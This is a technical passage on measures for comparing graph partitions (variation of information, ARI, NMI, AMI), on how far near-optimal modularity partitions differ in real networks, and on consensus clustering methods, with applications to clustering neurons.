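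### A distance between partitions

The variation of information (VI), which Meilă introduced to compare clusterings, adds up what each partition leaves unknown about the other:

VI(A, B) = H(A) + H(B) − 2I(A, B)

Variation of information (VI) is a distance between two partitions, so identical partitions score 0 and larger values mean less agreement. It is the sum of the uncertainty that each partition leaves about the other. If each leaves one bit, their VI is 2 bits. Some papers use natural logarithms, which give 1.39 nats for the same distance.

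VI has the properties of an ordinary distance, including the triangle inequality, which means that going from one partition to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. In the ring, the partition into 24 single cliques is 1 bit from each tiling, so it lies halfway between them.

VI is also local, so in the example with the rearranged small clusters it is 2.32 bits whether the unchanged 60 nodes form one cluster or twelve. By VI, these two partitions are further apart than the two tilings, whereas ARI rates them as closer (0.91 against 0.40). Cutting the large cluster in half gives a partition only 0.5 bits from the original. If every node matters equally to the researcher, VI gives the more sensible ordering here.

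Fortunato and Hric recommend measures based on information theory and think VI especially promising, but its values are hard to interpret alone. Two unrelated divisions of a graph into equal halves have a VI of 2 bits, the most that two clusters allow. The tilings also have a VI of 2 bits, even though they share a good deal of structure. The largest possible VI is log N, so the scale depends on the size of the graph. Dividing by log N keeps the score between 0 and 1 but doesn't remove the dependence on the number of clusters. Fortunato and Hric also warn that VI may be unsuitable for very dissimilar partitions, and Gates, Wood and colleagues found that it behaved oddly when cluster sizes were very unequal.

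### A partition and its refinement

One partition refines another if each of its clusters lies entirely inside a cluster of the other. The 24 single cliques refine both tilings, and putting every node in a cluster of its own refines every partition. The scores treat these cases very differently:

| Compared with the first tiling | ARI | NMI | AMI | VI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The second tiling | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 2.00 |
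| The 24 single cliques | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 120 single nodes | 0 | 0.68 | 0 | 3.32 |

The partition into single nodes contains no information about the graph, yet its NMI with the first tiling is almost as high as the second tiling's. Its ARI and AMI are both 0, as they should be.

ARI has the opposite fault, because it can be low even when one partition only merges the other's groups. The tiling and the single cliques are compatible, since every clique stays whole, but their ARI is only 0.60. *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* (Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman, 2023) gives an example with 27 objects, in which one partition has nine groups of three and the other merges them into three groups of nine. Their ARI is just 0.32. In modularity searches, the resolution limit and the choice of γ both lead to merged modules, so a low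 ARI may mean that two searches found different modules or that they found the same modules at different scales.

Jerdee and colleagues argue that a single symmetric number can't express that one partition refines another. Knowing someone's city tells you their country, but not the other way around. In their example, the fine partition gives all the information in the coarse one, while the coarse one gives only half of the information in the fine one. Reporting the two directions separately would identify a refinement.

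### Two biases in NMI

That paper is mainly about how researchers judge clustering algorithms. They usually run an algorithm on graphs whose true communities are known and report the NMI between its output and the true communities. Jerdee and colleagues identify two biases in this procedure.

Mutual information can be treated as a saving in communication. Suppose a sender wants to transmit the true partition to a receiver who already has the algorithm's output. The sender first transmits the contingency table, then identifies the true partition among those consistent with the table. Standard mutual information leaves out the information needed to send the table. If the algorithm puts every node in its own cluster, the table spells out the true partition in full and nothing remains to be sent, so a worthless output appears to save the entire message.

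The other bias comes from the denominator. Ordinary NMI divides the mutual information by the average entropy of the true partition and the algorithm's output, so the divisor changes from one algorithm to the next. Jerdee and colleagues construct a case in which output A has higher mutual information with the true partition, but output B has the higher NMI because its entropy is lower.

Their replacement, the asymmetrically normalised reduced mutual information, accounts for the information needed to describe the table and divides by the true partition's score against itself. An output that puts every node in its own cluster then scores 0 if the true groups are of equal size. The two tilings score about 0.52 on this measure, compared with 0.72 on ordinary NMI.

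AMI already corrects part of the problem. *Improved mutual information measure for classification and community detection* (2019) showed that the amount AMI subtracts equals the paper's own calculation of the information needed to send a contingency table, if every labelling with the given cluster sizes is equally likely. Jerdee and colleagues object that most such labellings are unrelated to the true one and spread their nodes evenly over the table, while tables in practice have most of their nodes in a few cells. They also acknowledge that AMI and their own measure gave fairly similar results in their tests.

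Those tests compared six algorithms on a large set of artificial graphs with 200 to 51,200 nodes and known communities. The three best were modularity maximisation with γ = 1 and with γ = 10, and InfoMap, which looks for communities that a random walker rarely leaves. InfoMap scored highest on every measure for large graphs with clear communities. On smaller graphs, or those with weaker communities, γ = 10 mostly scored highest on ordinary NMI, while γ = 1 scored highest on the corrected measure.

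The corrected measure is more believable. In many of the graphs where the two disagreed, the search with γ = 10 found far too many communities, an error that ordinary NMI doesn't penalise. Its NMI score indicated some success even on graphs where the communities were so weak that most other measures indicated total failure. For neuron clusters, this means that raising γ can increase the NMI between runs just by making the clusters smaller.

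The argument for an asymmetric measure applies less well to two runs of the same search, because neither run is the ground truth. Jerdee and colleagues accept that a symmetric measure may be preferable in such a case. A symmetric denominator is therefore reasonable, but ordinary NMI is still a poor choice because it leaves out the information needed to specify the contingency table.

### What counts as chance

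ARI and AMI are 0 for random partitions, but there are several ways to draw a partition at random. Gates and Ahn consider three. The standard one keeps the number and sizes of the clusters and shuffles the nodes. The second draws with equal probability from all partitions with a given number of clusters, and the third does the same from all partitions of the nodes.

For the tilings, ARI is 0.40 with shuffling, 0.45 with the number of clusters fixed at twelve, and −0.47 with random partitions drawn from all partitions. The last score is negative because a random partition of 120 nodes has about 33 clusters on average. Two such partitions agree in keeping most pairs apart, so their expected Rand index is 0.943, higher than the tilings' 0.916. The negative score reflects the tilings' larger clusters and doesn't mean that they have nothing in common.

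Gates and Ahn show that the choice of random model can also change conclusions on real data. They ran K-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a preset number of clusters, 400 times on images of handwritten digits. The cluster sizes differed in almost every run, so the standard model was wrong to assume fixed sizes. Assuming only a fixed number of clusters instead changed which runs ranked as closest to the true digits. They also clustered the tissue samples from 35 studies of gene activity in cancer. In seven studies, the clusters matched the known groups better than chance according to the standard ARI, but worse than chance when only the number of clusters was fixed, and in three others the reverse happened.

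Gates and Ahn advise choosing the random model according to what the algorithm holds fixed. Louvain and Leiden fix neither the number of clusters nor their sizes, so the advice, taken literally, would mean drawing from all partitions. Gates and Ahn call that an extreme case and suggest using the range of cluster numbers that a method actually produces. The standard version is a reasonable default as long as the paper names it and nobody draws strong conclusions from the exact position of zero.

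Two searches of the same graph can easily score above zero, because both use the graph's edges and the three random models don't. Even on a random graph without modules, two runs will probably keep some tightly connected nodes together and score above zero. Agreement beyond chance therefore shows that the searches responded to the same graph, but not that the graph has modules.

Fortunato and Hric prefer to report a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the observed agreement exceeds the random average. The z-score measures whether agreement is distinguishable from chance, but not how strong it is. In a graph with thousands of nodes, even weak agreement can have a very large z-score.

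### A score for each node

A single number can't show whether two partitions disagree a little about every node or completely about a few. Gates, Wood and colleagues designed element-centric similarity to give each node its own score. Imagine a walker who starts at a node and keeps jumping to random members of its cluster, with occasional returns to the start. The score compares where the walker spends time under each partition. The general definition can handle overlapping and nested clusters, but for ordinary partitions it reduces to

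S_i = (nodes shared by the two clusters containing i) / (size of the larger of those clusters)

The similarity of the two partitions is the average over all nodes.

Every node in the ring scores 5/10 = 0.5 between the two tilings, so the disagreement is evenly spread. Comparing the 24 single cliques with a partition that merges one neighbouring pair gives a score of 0.5 for the ten nodes in that pair and 1 for the other 110, for an average of 0.96. A list of node scores would show the researcher which pair was merged.

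With many partitions, one can average each node's score over all pairs of them. Gates and colleagues did this for 100 runs of K-means on 1,797 handwritten digits. The runs grouped the zeros correctly and consistently, but their grouping of some threes and eights varied. They grouped some ones and nines consistently but incorrectly. Consistent grouping therefore does not guarantee correct grouping, and the difference is hard to check for neurons because their correct grouping is unknown.

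The measure isn't corrected for chance. Two random partitions with the ring's cluster sizes would score about 0.17 on average, because a node's clusters in the two partitions always share at least that node. Gates and colleagues defend this by arguing that partitions with the same number and sizes of clusters do have something in common. A reader still needs the random average to judge whether 0.3 is a high score.

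None of these measures can show whether the cliques survived, because they all depend only on the contingency table. In both tilings the cliques are intact, so the searches found the same small modules and grouped them differently. If the second partition had instead cut across the cliques, taking some nodes from each, but still split every old cluster five and five between two new ones, the modules would have been broken up, yet the table would contain the same numbers and every score would be the same. To distinguish these cases, a researcher has to check which nodes share each cell and whether the same sets of nodes stay together in further runs.

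### What to report

A paper that claims stable clusters should report at least two different kinds of score, such as ARI and VI, because when they disagree, the reason is often informative. In the example with one large cluster and twelve small ones, the clustering would look almost perfectly stable from its ARI of 0.91, but the VI of 2.32 bits would lead a researcher to check and find that only the large cluster had survived. NMI is useful mainly for comparison with older papers, and a paper that reports it should state which denominator it uses.

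The number of clusters in each partition and their sizes belong next to the scores. Without them, a reader can't tell whether an NMI of 0.5 is above the random level, whether 2 bits is a large distance, or whether a low ARI comes from one partition refining the other. Fortunato and Hric illustrate how much the choice of score can matter by comparing two algorithms on the same artificial graphs. One clearly outperformed the other on a version of NMI, but on a measure related to ARI its lead was smaller, and it did worse than the other when the communities were weak.

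Finally, the paper should show the scores for all pairs of runs, not just their average. Ten runs give 45 pairs. If five runs find the first tiling and five find the second, 20 pairs have an ARI of 1 and 25 have an ARI of 0.40. No pair has the average score of 0.67, which could be mistaken for moderate agreement between all runs when there are two partitions, each reproduced perfectly in five runs. The 45 scores are also not independent, since each run appears in nine of them, so a standard error that treats them as independent will generally be too small.

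## How different near-optimal partitions are in real networks

In the ring of cliques, two partitions with the same Q can pair every clique with a different neighbor. Real graphs are less regular, and we can't tell from the formula for Q how different their best partitions are. Most programs return only one high-scoring partition, and *Partition Space Maps for Community Detection* (2026) notes that the number and spread of near-optimal partitions often remain unexplored.

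### The metabolism of a bacterium

Good and colleagues used simulated annealing to sample about 1,200 partitions of the metabolic network of *Treponema pallidum*, the bacterium that causes syphilis. The network's largest connected part has 482 nodes and 1,223 edges. Each run starts from a random partition and proposes one change at a time, usually moving a node to another cluster. The program accepts any change that raises Q. It accepts a change that lowers Q with probability exp(−|ΔQ|/T), and it reduces the temperature T during the run, so it accepts such changes less often over time. Early in a run, the search can therefore leave a poor local maximum, which Louvain can't do because it only accepts improvements.

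Good and colleagues wanted to know whether the local maxima disagreed about large clusters or only about small ones. They kept the k′ largest clusters of each partition, merged the rest into one, and recalculated the average variation of information (VI) between partitions. For example, two partitions of 480 nodes might share nine clusters of 40 nodes but divide the other 120 nodes into small clusters in unrelated ways. Merging the small clusters would make the partitions identical. If the partitions disagreed about the nine large clusters, merging the small ones would change the VI little.

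Keeping only the nine largest clusters reduced the average distance by just 0.05%, compared with 13% in a random graph with the same degrees. The distance fell below half its original value only when two clusters were kept. The metabolic networks of two other bacteria gave similar results. So a researcher can't assume that near-optimal partitions agree on the largest clusters and differ only in the smaller ones.

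Part of this result follows from how VI is calculated. VI counts every node equally, so large clusters account for most of the distance if they contain most of the nodes. In this graph, splitting a cluster of 100 nodes in half moves a partition by 0.21 bits, while splitting a cluster of ten moves it by 0.02. Merging can also create new disagreement. If two partitions share a cluster that ranks ninth by size in one and tenth in the other, the procedure keeps it in the first and dissolves it in the second. Even with these effects, the large clusters don't look stable, because more than half of the distance remained when only the three largest were kept. Most readers of a modularity study would look at those three first.

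The comparison with the random graph is weaker evidence. Good and colleagues infer from it that the random graph's partitions agree more about their largest clusters, but the 13% and the 0.05% are shares of each graph's own average distance. So the random graph's partitions could start further apart, lose a larger share of that distance, and still disagree more about their largest clusters.

### Why Louvain finds less variety

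Good and colleagues also compared 301 distinct partitions from Louvain with 292 from annealing that moved single nodes and 200 from annealing that could also merge and split clusters. All three sets scored highly but hardly overlapped, and even the two versions of annealing found mostly different partitions.

Louvain's partitions were also more alike than those from annealing. For each partition, Good and colleagues calculated the average number of internal edges per node in a cluster. The standard deviation of this average was 0.095 across Louvain's partitions and 0.223 across annealing's. Cluster sizes varied less under Louvain too.

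This is probably because the search seed changes only the order in which Louvain visits nodes, not its starting point or the kind of move it makes. Annealing starts from a different point each time and can undo its early choices. Good and colleagues note that Louvain was designed for speed, not to produce a representative sample. Agreement between ten Louvain runs may therefore reflect the algorithm as much as the graph, and running a second algorithm is a better check than running Louvain with ten more seeds.

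### Brain networks

Correlation graphs of neurons have more in common with functional brain networks. Rubinov and Sporns (2011) studied 18 of these networks, each with 112 brain regions, in *Weight-conserving characterization of complex functional brain networks*. Each network was an average over the scans of people at one site, and its edges were the positive and negative correlations between the regions' resting activity.

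They ran Louvain 1,000 times on each network, improved the results by moving single nodes, and then made random changes to produce a million candidates. They kept every partition that scored within 1% of the best one found. This standard is clearer than the metabolic study's, which only required a partition to be a local maximum.

For comparison, they shuffled the connections of each network while preserving the weights and, very nearly, the total weight at each region. The partitions of the shuffled networks were much further apart than those of the real ones, which supports the doubt about the 13% figure. However, the distances between the partitions of the real networks "remained substantial".

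The real networks also had more near-optimal partitions than the shuffled ones. So one graph can have more near-optimal partitions than another even when its partitions are more alike. The 1% rule may explain some of the difference in number, because the shuffled networks had lower scores and therefore a smaller margin.

Results were similar for artificial networks with four modules. When the modules were clear, the search found about one near-optimal partition. It found many when the modules were half scrambled. When the network was random, it found fewer than in the half-scrambled case, but they differed greatly from one another. This agrees with the earlier derivation, in which wrongly merging two of four equal groups can lower Q by as much as 0.125.

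Rubinov and Sporns also tried keeping only the strongest connections and ignoring their weights. The networks reduced to the strongest 10% of connections had many more near-optimal partitions than the full networks. This conflicts with Good and colleagues, who had expected dense weighted graphs to have more near-ties. Deleting weak edges from a neuron graph therefore doesn't necessarily make its clusters more definite, and may make them less so.

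Pairs of regions that shared a cluster in more than 90% of cases, across all 18 networks, formed four modules that broadly agreed with earlier studies. But 41 of the 112 regions belonged to none of these modules. That count reflects both disagreement between searches and differences between sites, and partitions from different sites differed more than partitions from the same site.

### Graphs small enough to solve exactly

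The highest possible Q was not known in any of these studies, so some of the variety may come from searches that stopped too early. Aref, Mostajabdaveh and Chheda (2023), in *Heuristic Modularity Maximization Algorithms for Community Detection Rarely Return an Optimal Partition*, argue that this is the main problem. They found every optimal partition of 60 real networks and 20 random graphs, none with more than 2,812 edges.

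They did this with integer programming. Each pair of nodes gets a variable that is 0 if the two are in the same group and 1 if they are not. Constraints rule out contradictions, such as grouping A with B and B with C but not A with C. The solver searches for good partitions while calculating an upper limit on what the remaining possibilities could score. When the limit equals the best score found, the partition with that score is provably optimal.

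Weng and Hahn (2026) describe a simple limit of this kind in *Exact computation of the network modularity with branch-and-bound*. Once the program has assigned some of the nodes, it scores every pair that includes an unassigned node as if the pair were placed the better way, which is together if it has more edge weight than chance predicts and apart if it has less. There may be no real partition with this score, but if the score is below that of the best partition found so far, the program can discard every way of completing the assignment. Near-ties make such proofs slower because the program can discard options that lead to almost the same score only late in the search.

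Aref and colleagues tested eight fast algorithms against the true optima. Combo, which can merge, split and recombine whole clusters, returned an optimal partition for 55% of the graphs. Leiden did so for 36.2% and Louvain for 18.7%, and the average over all eight was 19.4%.

This average is somewhat unfair. One of the eight, Zhang and Moore's message-passing method, scored 0%, but it looks for a consensus of many good partitions instead of the best one. Another builds a hierarchy of clusters at several scales, and a third adds information about small dense patterns before clustering. Without these three, the average is about 30%. That is still low, but a researcher who kept the best of many runs would probably do better.

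The algorithms' outputs were often unlike any optimal partition. Except with Combo, many had an adjusted mutual information (AMI) below 0.6 with the closest optimum. These low values are better evidence of dissimilarity than the comparison Aref and colleagues make between the percentages lost in AMI and in Q. They call the dissimilarity disproportionate because the AMI loss was usually larger, but the two percentages aren't comparable. In the ring of 24 cliques, the partition into single cliques keeps every clique intact and reaches 99.6% of the highest Q, yet its AMI with an optimal partition is only 0.80.

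### What a unique optimum proves

Aref and colleagues found that 89% of their graphs had just one optimal partition. When a graph had several, they were usually almost the same. For example, a protein network had four, which differed only in the placement of two nodes. Aref and colleagues conclude that the many competing partitions result from failing to maximise modularity, and that an optimal partition is usually distinct from the rest.

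A graph can have one optimum and a great many near-ties, so the conclusion doesn't follow. In a ring of 21 cliques, the partition into single cliques is the only optimum, but 24,475 others, made by merging some neighbouring cliques into pairs, score within 0.0021 of it. Exact ties are even less likely in a weighted graph, because small differences in the weights nearly always give one partition the highest score. Good and colleagues accept that an optimum exists, but question how much scientific value it has when so many different partitions score only slightly lower.

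Aref and colleagues did find two very different optima for one graph, in which the nodes are the contiguous US states and the edges are their land borders. The two partitions have an AMI of 0.34, and the researchers say that one combines five communities of the other.

If that means five clusters became one, the two scores can't be exactly equal. In an optimal partition, merging two clusters can't raise Q. The change in Q from merging all five is the sum of the changes from the ten pairwise mergers, so it can be zero only if each of those is zero. This requires an edge between every two of the clusters. But the clusters of an optimal partition are connected, and five connected regions on a flat map can't all border one another. Perhaps the description is loose. Or the solver may have counted a near-tie as a tie, in which case the example would support Good and colleagues.

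### A lead in the sixth decimal place

Another of their examples, a network of friendships between Facebook users, has an optimal partition with 28 clusters and Q = 0.7157714. Combo's partition has 13 clusters and Q = 0.7157709. The AMI between the two partitions is 0.949, so most of the structure is the same despite the different numbers of clusters.

The cluster counts probably exaggerate the difference. A longer version of the study, *Analyzing Modularity Maximization in Approximation, Heuristic, and Graph Neural Network Algorithms* (Aref and Mostajabdaveh, 2023), shows only the largest connected part of this network, so the network must have other, separate pieces. A node with no edges can join any cluster without changing Q. Merging two separate pieces with one edge each lowers Q by 2/m², which in a graph of 2,000 edges is 0.0000005, the same as Combo's shortfall. Some of the missing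 clusters may therefore be small pieces that Combo merged.

On this network, a variant of Leiden reached a Q of 0.7153755, lower than Combo's, but its partition was more similar to the optimum than Combo's was. It had 28 clusters and an AMI of 0.971 with the optimum.

A lead of 0.0000005 also means little if the data could be wrong. In a graph with at most 2,812 edges, one edge carries at least 0.00036 of the total weight, about 700 times the lead. A single missing friendship could reverse the order of two partitions if one of them puts the two friends together and the other doesn't. *Modularity and random graphs* (2025) gives an example in which one edge, possibly a mistake in the data, determines whether every optimal partition splits a certain group or none does. The same paper proves that the highest Q is robust to small changes in the edges. Group membership can therefore be unstable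 even when the highest Q is stable and the graph is solved exactly.

When a neuron graph is built from correlations, every edge weight has some error. Suppose such a graph has 10,000 edges with an average weight of 0.2, and each weight has the sampling error of 0.03 estimated earlier for 1,000 contexts. If two partitions treat 1,000 of these edges differently, and the errors are independent, the errors shift the difference between the partitions' scores by about 0.0005. A score difference much smaller than that isn't a reason to prefer either partition.

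Aref and colleagues are still right that poor searches cause some of the disagreement. An output with an AMI below 0.6 and a clearly lower Q isn't evidence that the graph is ambiguous. Their criticism also applies to the *T. pallidum* experiment, since its partitions were only local maxima. That network has 1,223 edges, which is within the size range they solved, so somebody could find its true optimum and repeat the test using only partitions whose Q is within, say, 0.001 of the maximum. I expect the variety would shrink but not vanish.

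### Larger graphs

The longer study by Aref and Mostajabdaveh used 54 real networks and replaced the random graphs with 50 artificial ones that had built-in modules. The algorithms did much better on this set, finding an optimum 43.9% of the time on average, and Combo found one for 90.4% of the 104 graphs. The partitions that were not optimal were again often unlike the optimum, on three measures of similarity.

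Good and colleagues argued that the best partition becomes harder to find as a graph becomes more modular. At this size, the reverse seems true, since graphs that resembled random ones took the longest to solve. The two findings are compatible if the artificial graphs had few modules, because the number of near-ties grows rapidly only when there are many modules.

Most neuron graphs are still far too large for exact methods. A correlation graph that links every pair of neurons has 2,775 edges with only 75 neurons, and two fully connected layers of 100 neurons each have 10,000 edges between them. The graphs in both studies were unweighted, so we can't learn from them how edge weights affect the number of near-ties.

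The method in Aref and Ng's *Troika algorithm* (2025) handles weighted graphs with up to 5,000 edges on ordinary computers. It solves the clique partitioning problem, and modularity maximisation can be converted into that problem. However, the direct conversion gives a weight to every pair of nodes, so 5,000 edges correspond to about 100 nodes. The user can also stop the program once its partition is guaranteed to score within a chosen percentage of the maximum, but very different partitions may satisfy that guarantee. Weng and Hahn report that the running time of their exact method still grows exponentially in the worst case.

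A theoretical result for larger graphs is more encouraging. *The stochastic block model has the overlap graph property for modularity* (2026) considers random graphs with a fixed number of planted groups, in which nodes of the same group are more likely to share an edge. If the average degree grows with the size of the graph, any partition that scores close enough to the maximum must also be close to the planted one. A dense neuron graph with a few clear modules might behave this way. But the theorem assumes that the planted groups exist, which is what a researcher who clusters neurons is trying to establish.

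## Combining many partitions into one by consensus clustering

Exact methods can't yet handle most neuron graphs, so a researcher usually has a collection of high-scoring partitions that disagree. Picking the one with the highest Q means relying on score differences that may be smaller than the errors in the edge weights. Consensus clustering instead builds a new partition from the groupings that recur across the collection.

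### The median partition

The older approach looks for the median partition, the one with the smallest total distance to all the partitions in the collection. In *Parallel Algorithms for Median Consensus Clustering in Complex Networks*, Hussain, Halappanavar and colleagues (2024) measure the distance between two partitions by counting the pairs of nodes that one puts together and the other separates. Finding the median then resembles taking a majority vote on every pair, with a penalty wherever the consensus goes against the majority.

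These votes can contradict one another. Suppose one partition puts nodes A, B and C together, another separates only C, and a third separates only A. Two of the three partitions put A with B, two put B with C, and two keep A apart from C. No single partition can match all three majorities, and a large graph has far too many possible partitions to check them all. Hussain and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete, so practical programs look for a good compromise rather than the best one, as they do when maximising Q.

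The median may not be unique either. In the ring of 24 cliques, two tilings tie for the highest Q. If half of the input partitions are the first tiling and half are the second, any two neighbouring cliques are together in exactly half of the inputs, so merging them disagrees with as many inputs as separating them. All 103,682 partitions into single cliques and neighbouring pairs are then medians.

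### The co-assignment matrix

Most researchers who study brain networks use a different procedure, according to Betzel. It comes from Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2012), in *Consensus clustering in complex networks*:

1. Run the clustering algorithm n times on the graph, with a different search seed each time.
2. Build the co-assignment matrix. Its entry for nodes i and j is the fraction of the n partitions that put them in the same cluster.
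3. Set every entry below a threshold τ to zero.
4. Treat the matrix as a weighted graph and run the same algorithm on it n times.
5. If all n partitions are identical, stop. Otherwise, return to step 2 with the new partitions.

The consensus matrix is usually easier to cluster than the original graph. Nodes that nearly always share a cluster have heavy edges between them, even if they had no edge in the original graph, and edges between clusters are light. Lancichinetti and Fortunato found that one repetition was typically enough for all runs to agree.

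The threshold removes weak links, which they attribute mostly to nodes on the border between two clusters. If this cuts a node off from all the others, they restore its strongest link, so every node still ends up in a cluster. The final partition therefore doesn't distinguish a node that spent 55% of the runs in one cluster and 45% in another from one that never moved. Betzel warns that some nodes may have no clear consensus assignment, so it is worth publishing the matrix along with the partition to show which nodes these are.

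### How the threshold changes the answer

With equal numbers of the two tilings, two nodes in the same clique score 1, two nodes in neighbouring cliques score 0.5, and every other pair scores 0. The result depends on whether τ is above 0.5:

| Threshold | What remains of the matrix | Its best partition | Q in the original ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 24 disconnected cliques | 24 single cliques | 0.8674 |
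| 0.5 or below | A ring of linked cliques | 6 groups of four cliques | 0.8106 |

Each tiling scores 0.8712 in the original ring, so both results have a lower Q than every partition that went into them. Lancichinetti and Fortunato say that they aren't trying to improve the score, and that consensus partitions usually don't. This is an advantage in the ring, where a high threshold recovers the 24 cliques that modularity maximisation misses because of the resolution limit.

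A low threshold does worse than either tiling. The links of 0.5 join every node of a clique to every node of its neighbours, and there are 25 such links between two cliques where the original ring had a single edge. Larger groups therefore pay off. There are also four equally good ways to place the groups of four, so the runs still disagree. If all four placements turn up equally often and τ is zero, the best partition of the next matrix has groups of six cliques. Repeating the procedure then moves the result further from the cliques. (With real searches, some placements would turn up more often than others, and the runs would probably settle on one in the end.)

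The critical value of 0.5 is specific to this collection of partitions, and can differ for another graph or even for another search of the same graph. Louvain can stop at partitions that mix pairs with single cliques. If it returned each of the 103,682 partitions equally often, neighbouring cliques would score only 0.28. Lancichinetti and Fortunato analyse a graph in which random edges link each clique to about 20 others. A modularity search merges each clique with about two of these, so linked cliques score about 0.1, and a threshold of 0.3 separates them. The right threshold depends on how many ways there are to merge a module wrongly, which a researcher doesn't know before finding the modules.

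A threshold that is too high breaks real clusters into fragments. In tests on graphs with known communities, the best threshold varied with the algorithm. Louvain did best with a low threshold, simulated annealing with one between 0.5 and 0.7, and a greedy method by Clauset, Newman and Moore with a fairly high one.

Jeub, Sporns and Fortunato (2017), in *Multiresolution Consensus Clustering in Networks*, got a different result for an algorithm very similar to Louvain. On graphs generated with the same settings, a threshold of 0.9 worked much better than none. This may be because they ran the search further, restarting it until Q stopped rising. Restarting tends to merge more small communities, which leaves more wrong mergers for the threshold to undo. A later study that also found a low threshold better for Louvain used the small clusters from Louvain's first pass, before most of the merging.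 The correct clusters of neurons are unknown, so τ can't be tuned against them, and a paper should at least report how the clusters change with τ.

### Evidence that consensus helps

Lancichinetti and Fortunato's main test used benchmark graphs with 1,000 or 5,000 nodes and built-in communities of 10 to 50 nodes. The mixing parameter μ, the share of a node's edges that leave its community, controlled how hard the communities were to find. For each graph, they combined 150 partitions from one algorithm. Their appendix gives the number as 50 to 100 and reports that accuracy levelled off at about 50. For all four algorithms shown, the consensus was closer to the built-in communities than the individual partitions were on average.

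Consensus clustering improved the greedy method the most. At intermediate values of μ, the method's individual partitions were poor, but their consensus recovered the correct communities. At low values of μ, where the communities should be easiest to find, the consensus still differed noticeably from them. The greedy method was fairly stable there, so most runs produced the same errors and combining them corrected little.

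The benchmark results may not apply to graphs where different runs make the same mistakes. The benchmark graphs had many small communities, and a modularity search merges some of them by mistake. Different runs tend to merge different ones, so each wrong merger gets a low score in the co-assignment matrix. If every run merged the same two communities, that merger would score 1 and no threshold would remove it.

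Lancichinetti and Fortunato measured accuracy with normalised mutual information (NMI), which favours partitions with many small clusters. Jeub and colleagues also found that consensus clustering improved accuracy when measured with adjusted mutual information (AMI), so the gain isn't just an artefact of NMI. They compared the consensus with the input partition closest to the true communities, which is a harder standard than the average. When all the partitions came from γ = 1, their version of consensus was clearly more accurate than that closest partition, and the original version was about as accurate as theirs if its threshold was well chosen.

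Consensus did less well when γ varied from run to run, and the best single partition beat both kinds of consensus, especially at high μ. But a researcher can identify that partition only if they already know the communities, or at least the right γ, so consensus may still be better in practice.

Lancichinetti and Fortunato also tested stability on a network of 453 nodes and 2,050 edges from the worm *C. elegans*. They call it the worm's neural network, but that label is probably wrong because the worm has only 302 neurons. They ran an algorithm r times and recorded the consensus partition and the best single partition, which for the modularity methods is the one with the highest Q. They did this 20 times, then averaged the NMI over all 190 pairs of consensus partitions and, separately, over all 190 pairs of best partitions.

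For five of the six algorithms, the consensus partitions agreed more with one another than the best single partitions did. For the sixth, the greedy method, the average agreement was close for both. Adding runs always made the consensus more stable, whereas for two algorithms the best single partition became less stable at around ten runs. A network of physics papers gave similar results. These results are good evidence against the common practice of running Louvain many times and keeping the partition with the highest Q, at least if the aim is to get the same clusters again.

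Stability alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always puts every node in one cluster is perfectly stable. Lancichinetti and Fortunato therefore checked that the consensus resembled its inputs. They found that it was often closer to the inputs than the inputs were to each other, unless τ was too high. But the result of this comparison can depend on the score. With 50 copies of each tiling, the average NMI is 0.86 between two inputs and 0.88 between an input and the 24 single cliques. By the adjusted Rand index (ARI), the inputs are instead closer to each other (0.70) than to the cliques (0.60).

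### Thresholds based on chance

Instead of choosing τ by hand, one can base it on how often two nodes would share a cluster by chance. Bassett, Porter and colleagues (2012), in *Robust Detection of Dynamic Community Structure in Networks*, took 100 partitions of a network of 112 brain regions and shuffled the regions within each partition, keeping the cluster sizes fixed. No pair of regions shared a cluster in more than about 30 of the shuffled partitions, so they deleted every entry below this level from the matrix for the original partitions. They then clustered the remaining matrix 100 times, and all the runs typically agreed.

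In the ring, the same recipe gives a threshold of about 0.2, which keeps the links of 0.5 and produces groups of four cliques. Betzel describes a variant that subtracts the average of the matrix from every entry instead of using a threshold. In the ring, this average is 0.076, and the best result is again groups of four. Neighbouring cliques share a cluster far more often than chance predicts because an edge joins them, but this doesn't make them one module. A threshold based on chance removes an arbitrary choice but doesn't ensure that the remaining links lie inside modules.

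Jeub and colleagues address this by applying their test repeatedly. They keep node i in its cluster and place node j at random, which gives an expected co-assignment of

(size of i's cluster − 1)/(N − 1)

in each partition, where N is the number of nodes. They average this over the partitions. Two nodes count against being in the same cluster only if their observed score is significantly lower than expected, usually at the 5% level. The method then repeats the whole procedure inside each cluster it has found, using only the nodes of that cluster, until no further split is significant. The output is a hierarchy of clusters within clusters.

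Suppose this has produced a cluster of two neighbouring cliques. Half of the input partitions keep the ten nodes together and half divide them five and five, so the expected score is (1 + 4/9)/2 = 0.72. With 100 partitions, a score below about 0.66 is significant. Nodes in different cliques score 0.5, so the method separates the cliques. In the ring as a whole, that score counted as strong agreement.

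The method needs enough partitions for its significance test to work. If a node's cluster always contains 2% of the graph, an unrelated node has a 13% chance of never sharing it in 100 partitions, so even a score of zero isn't significant at the 5% level. With 150 partitions, the chance falls just below 5%. Jeub and colleagues used 250 partitions for graphs of 1,000 nodes and 1,000 partitions for graphs of 10,000 nodes. They also report that the method tends not to split clusters, and that in nearly all their tests the hierarchy contained intermediate levels that matched no real communities. The finest level was the most reliable, so the intermediate levels in a tree of neuron clusters may not reflect real structure.

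### Large graphs

The full matrix has an entry for every pair of nodes, which is five billion pairs for 100,000 neurons. In *Fast consensus clustering in complex networks*, Tandon, Albeshri and colleagues (2019) calculate only a small share of these. They start with the pairs that have an edge in the original graph. They then pick nodes at random, choose two neighbours of each, and add the score for those two if it is missing. They make as many of these picks as there are edges, so the matrix stays sparse if the graph is sparse.

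The sparse version of consensus clustering combines 20 partitions and stops when fewer than 2% of the non-zero entries in the consensus matrix are below 1, because a sparse matrix rarely reaches complete agreement. It was as accurate as the full procedure with Louvain and one other algorithm, but less accurate with the greedy method. Its running time grew as the number of nodes to the power 1.2, compared with 1.6 for the full procedure, so a graph ten times as large takes about 16 times as long instead of 40.

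How much this helps with neurons depends on the graph. A correlation graph that links nearly every pair of neurons is almost as dense as the full matrix, so this saves little. A graph of connection weights has no edges between neurons in the same layer, so the matrix would include those pairs only if the random picks added them.

Hussain and colleagues report that both the full and the fast procedure have difficulty converging when the inputs are very different, for example because they come from different kinds of algorithm. Such inputs may form several distinct families, and Peixoto's *Revealing Consensus and Dissensus between Network Partitions* (2021) shows that a single partition can't in general summarise these consistently.

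### Agreement on a graph without modules

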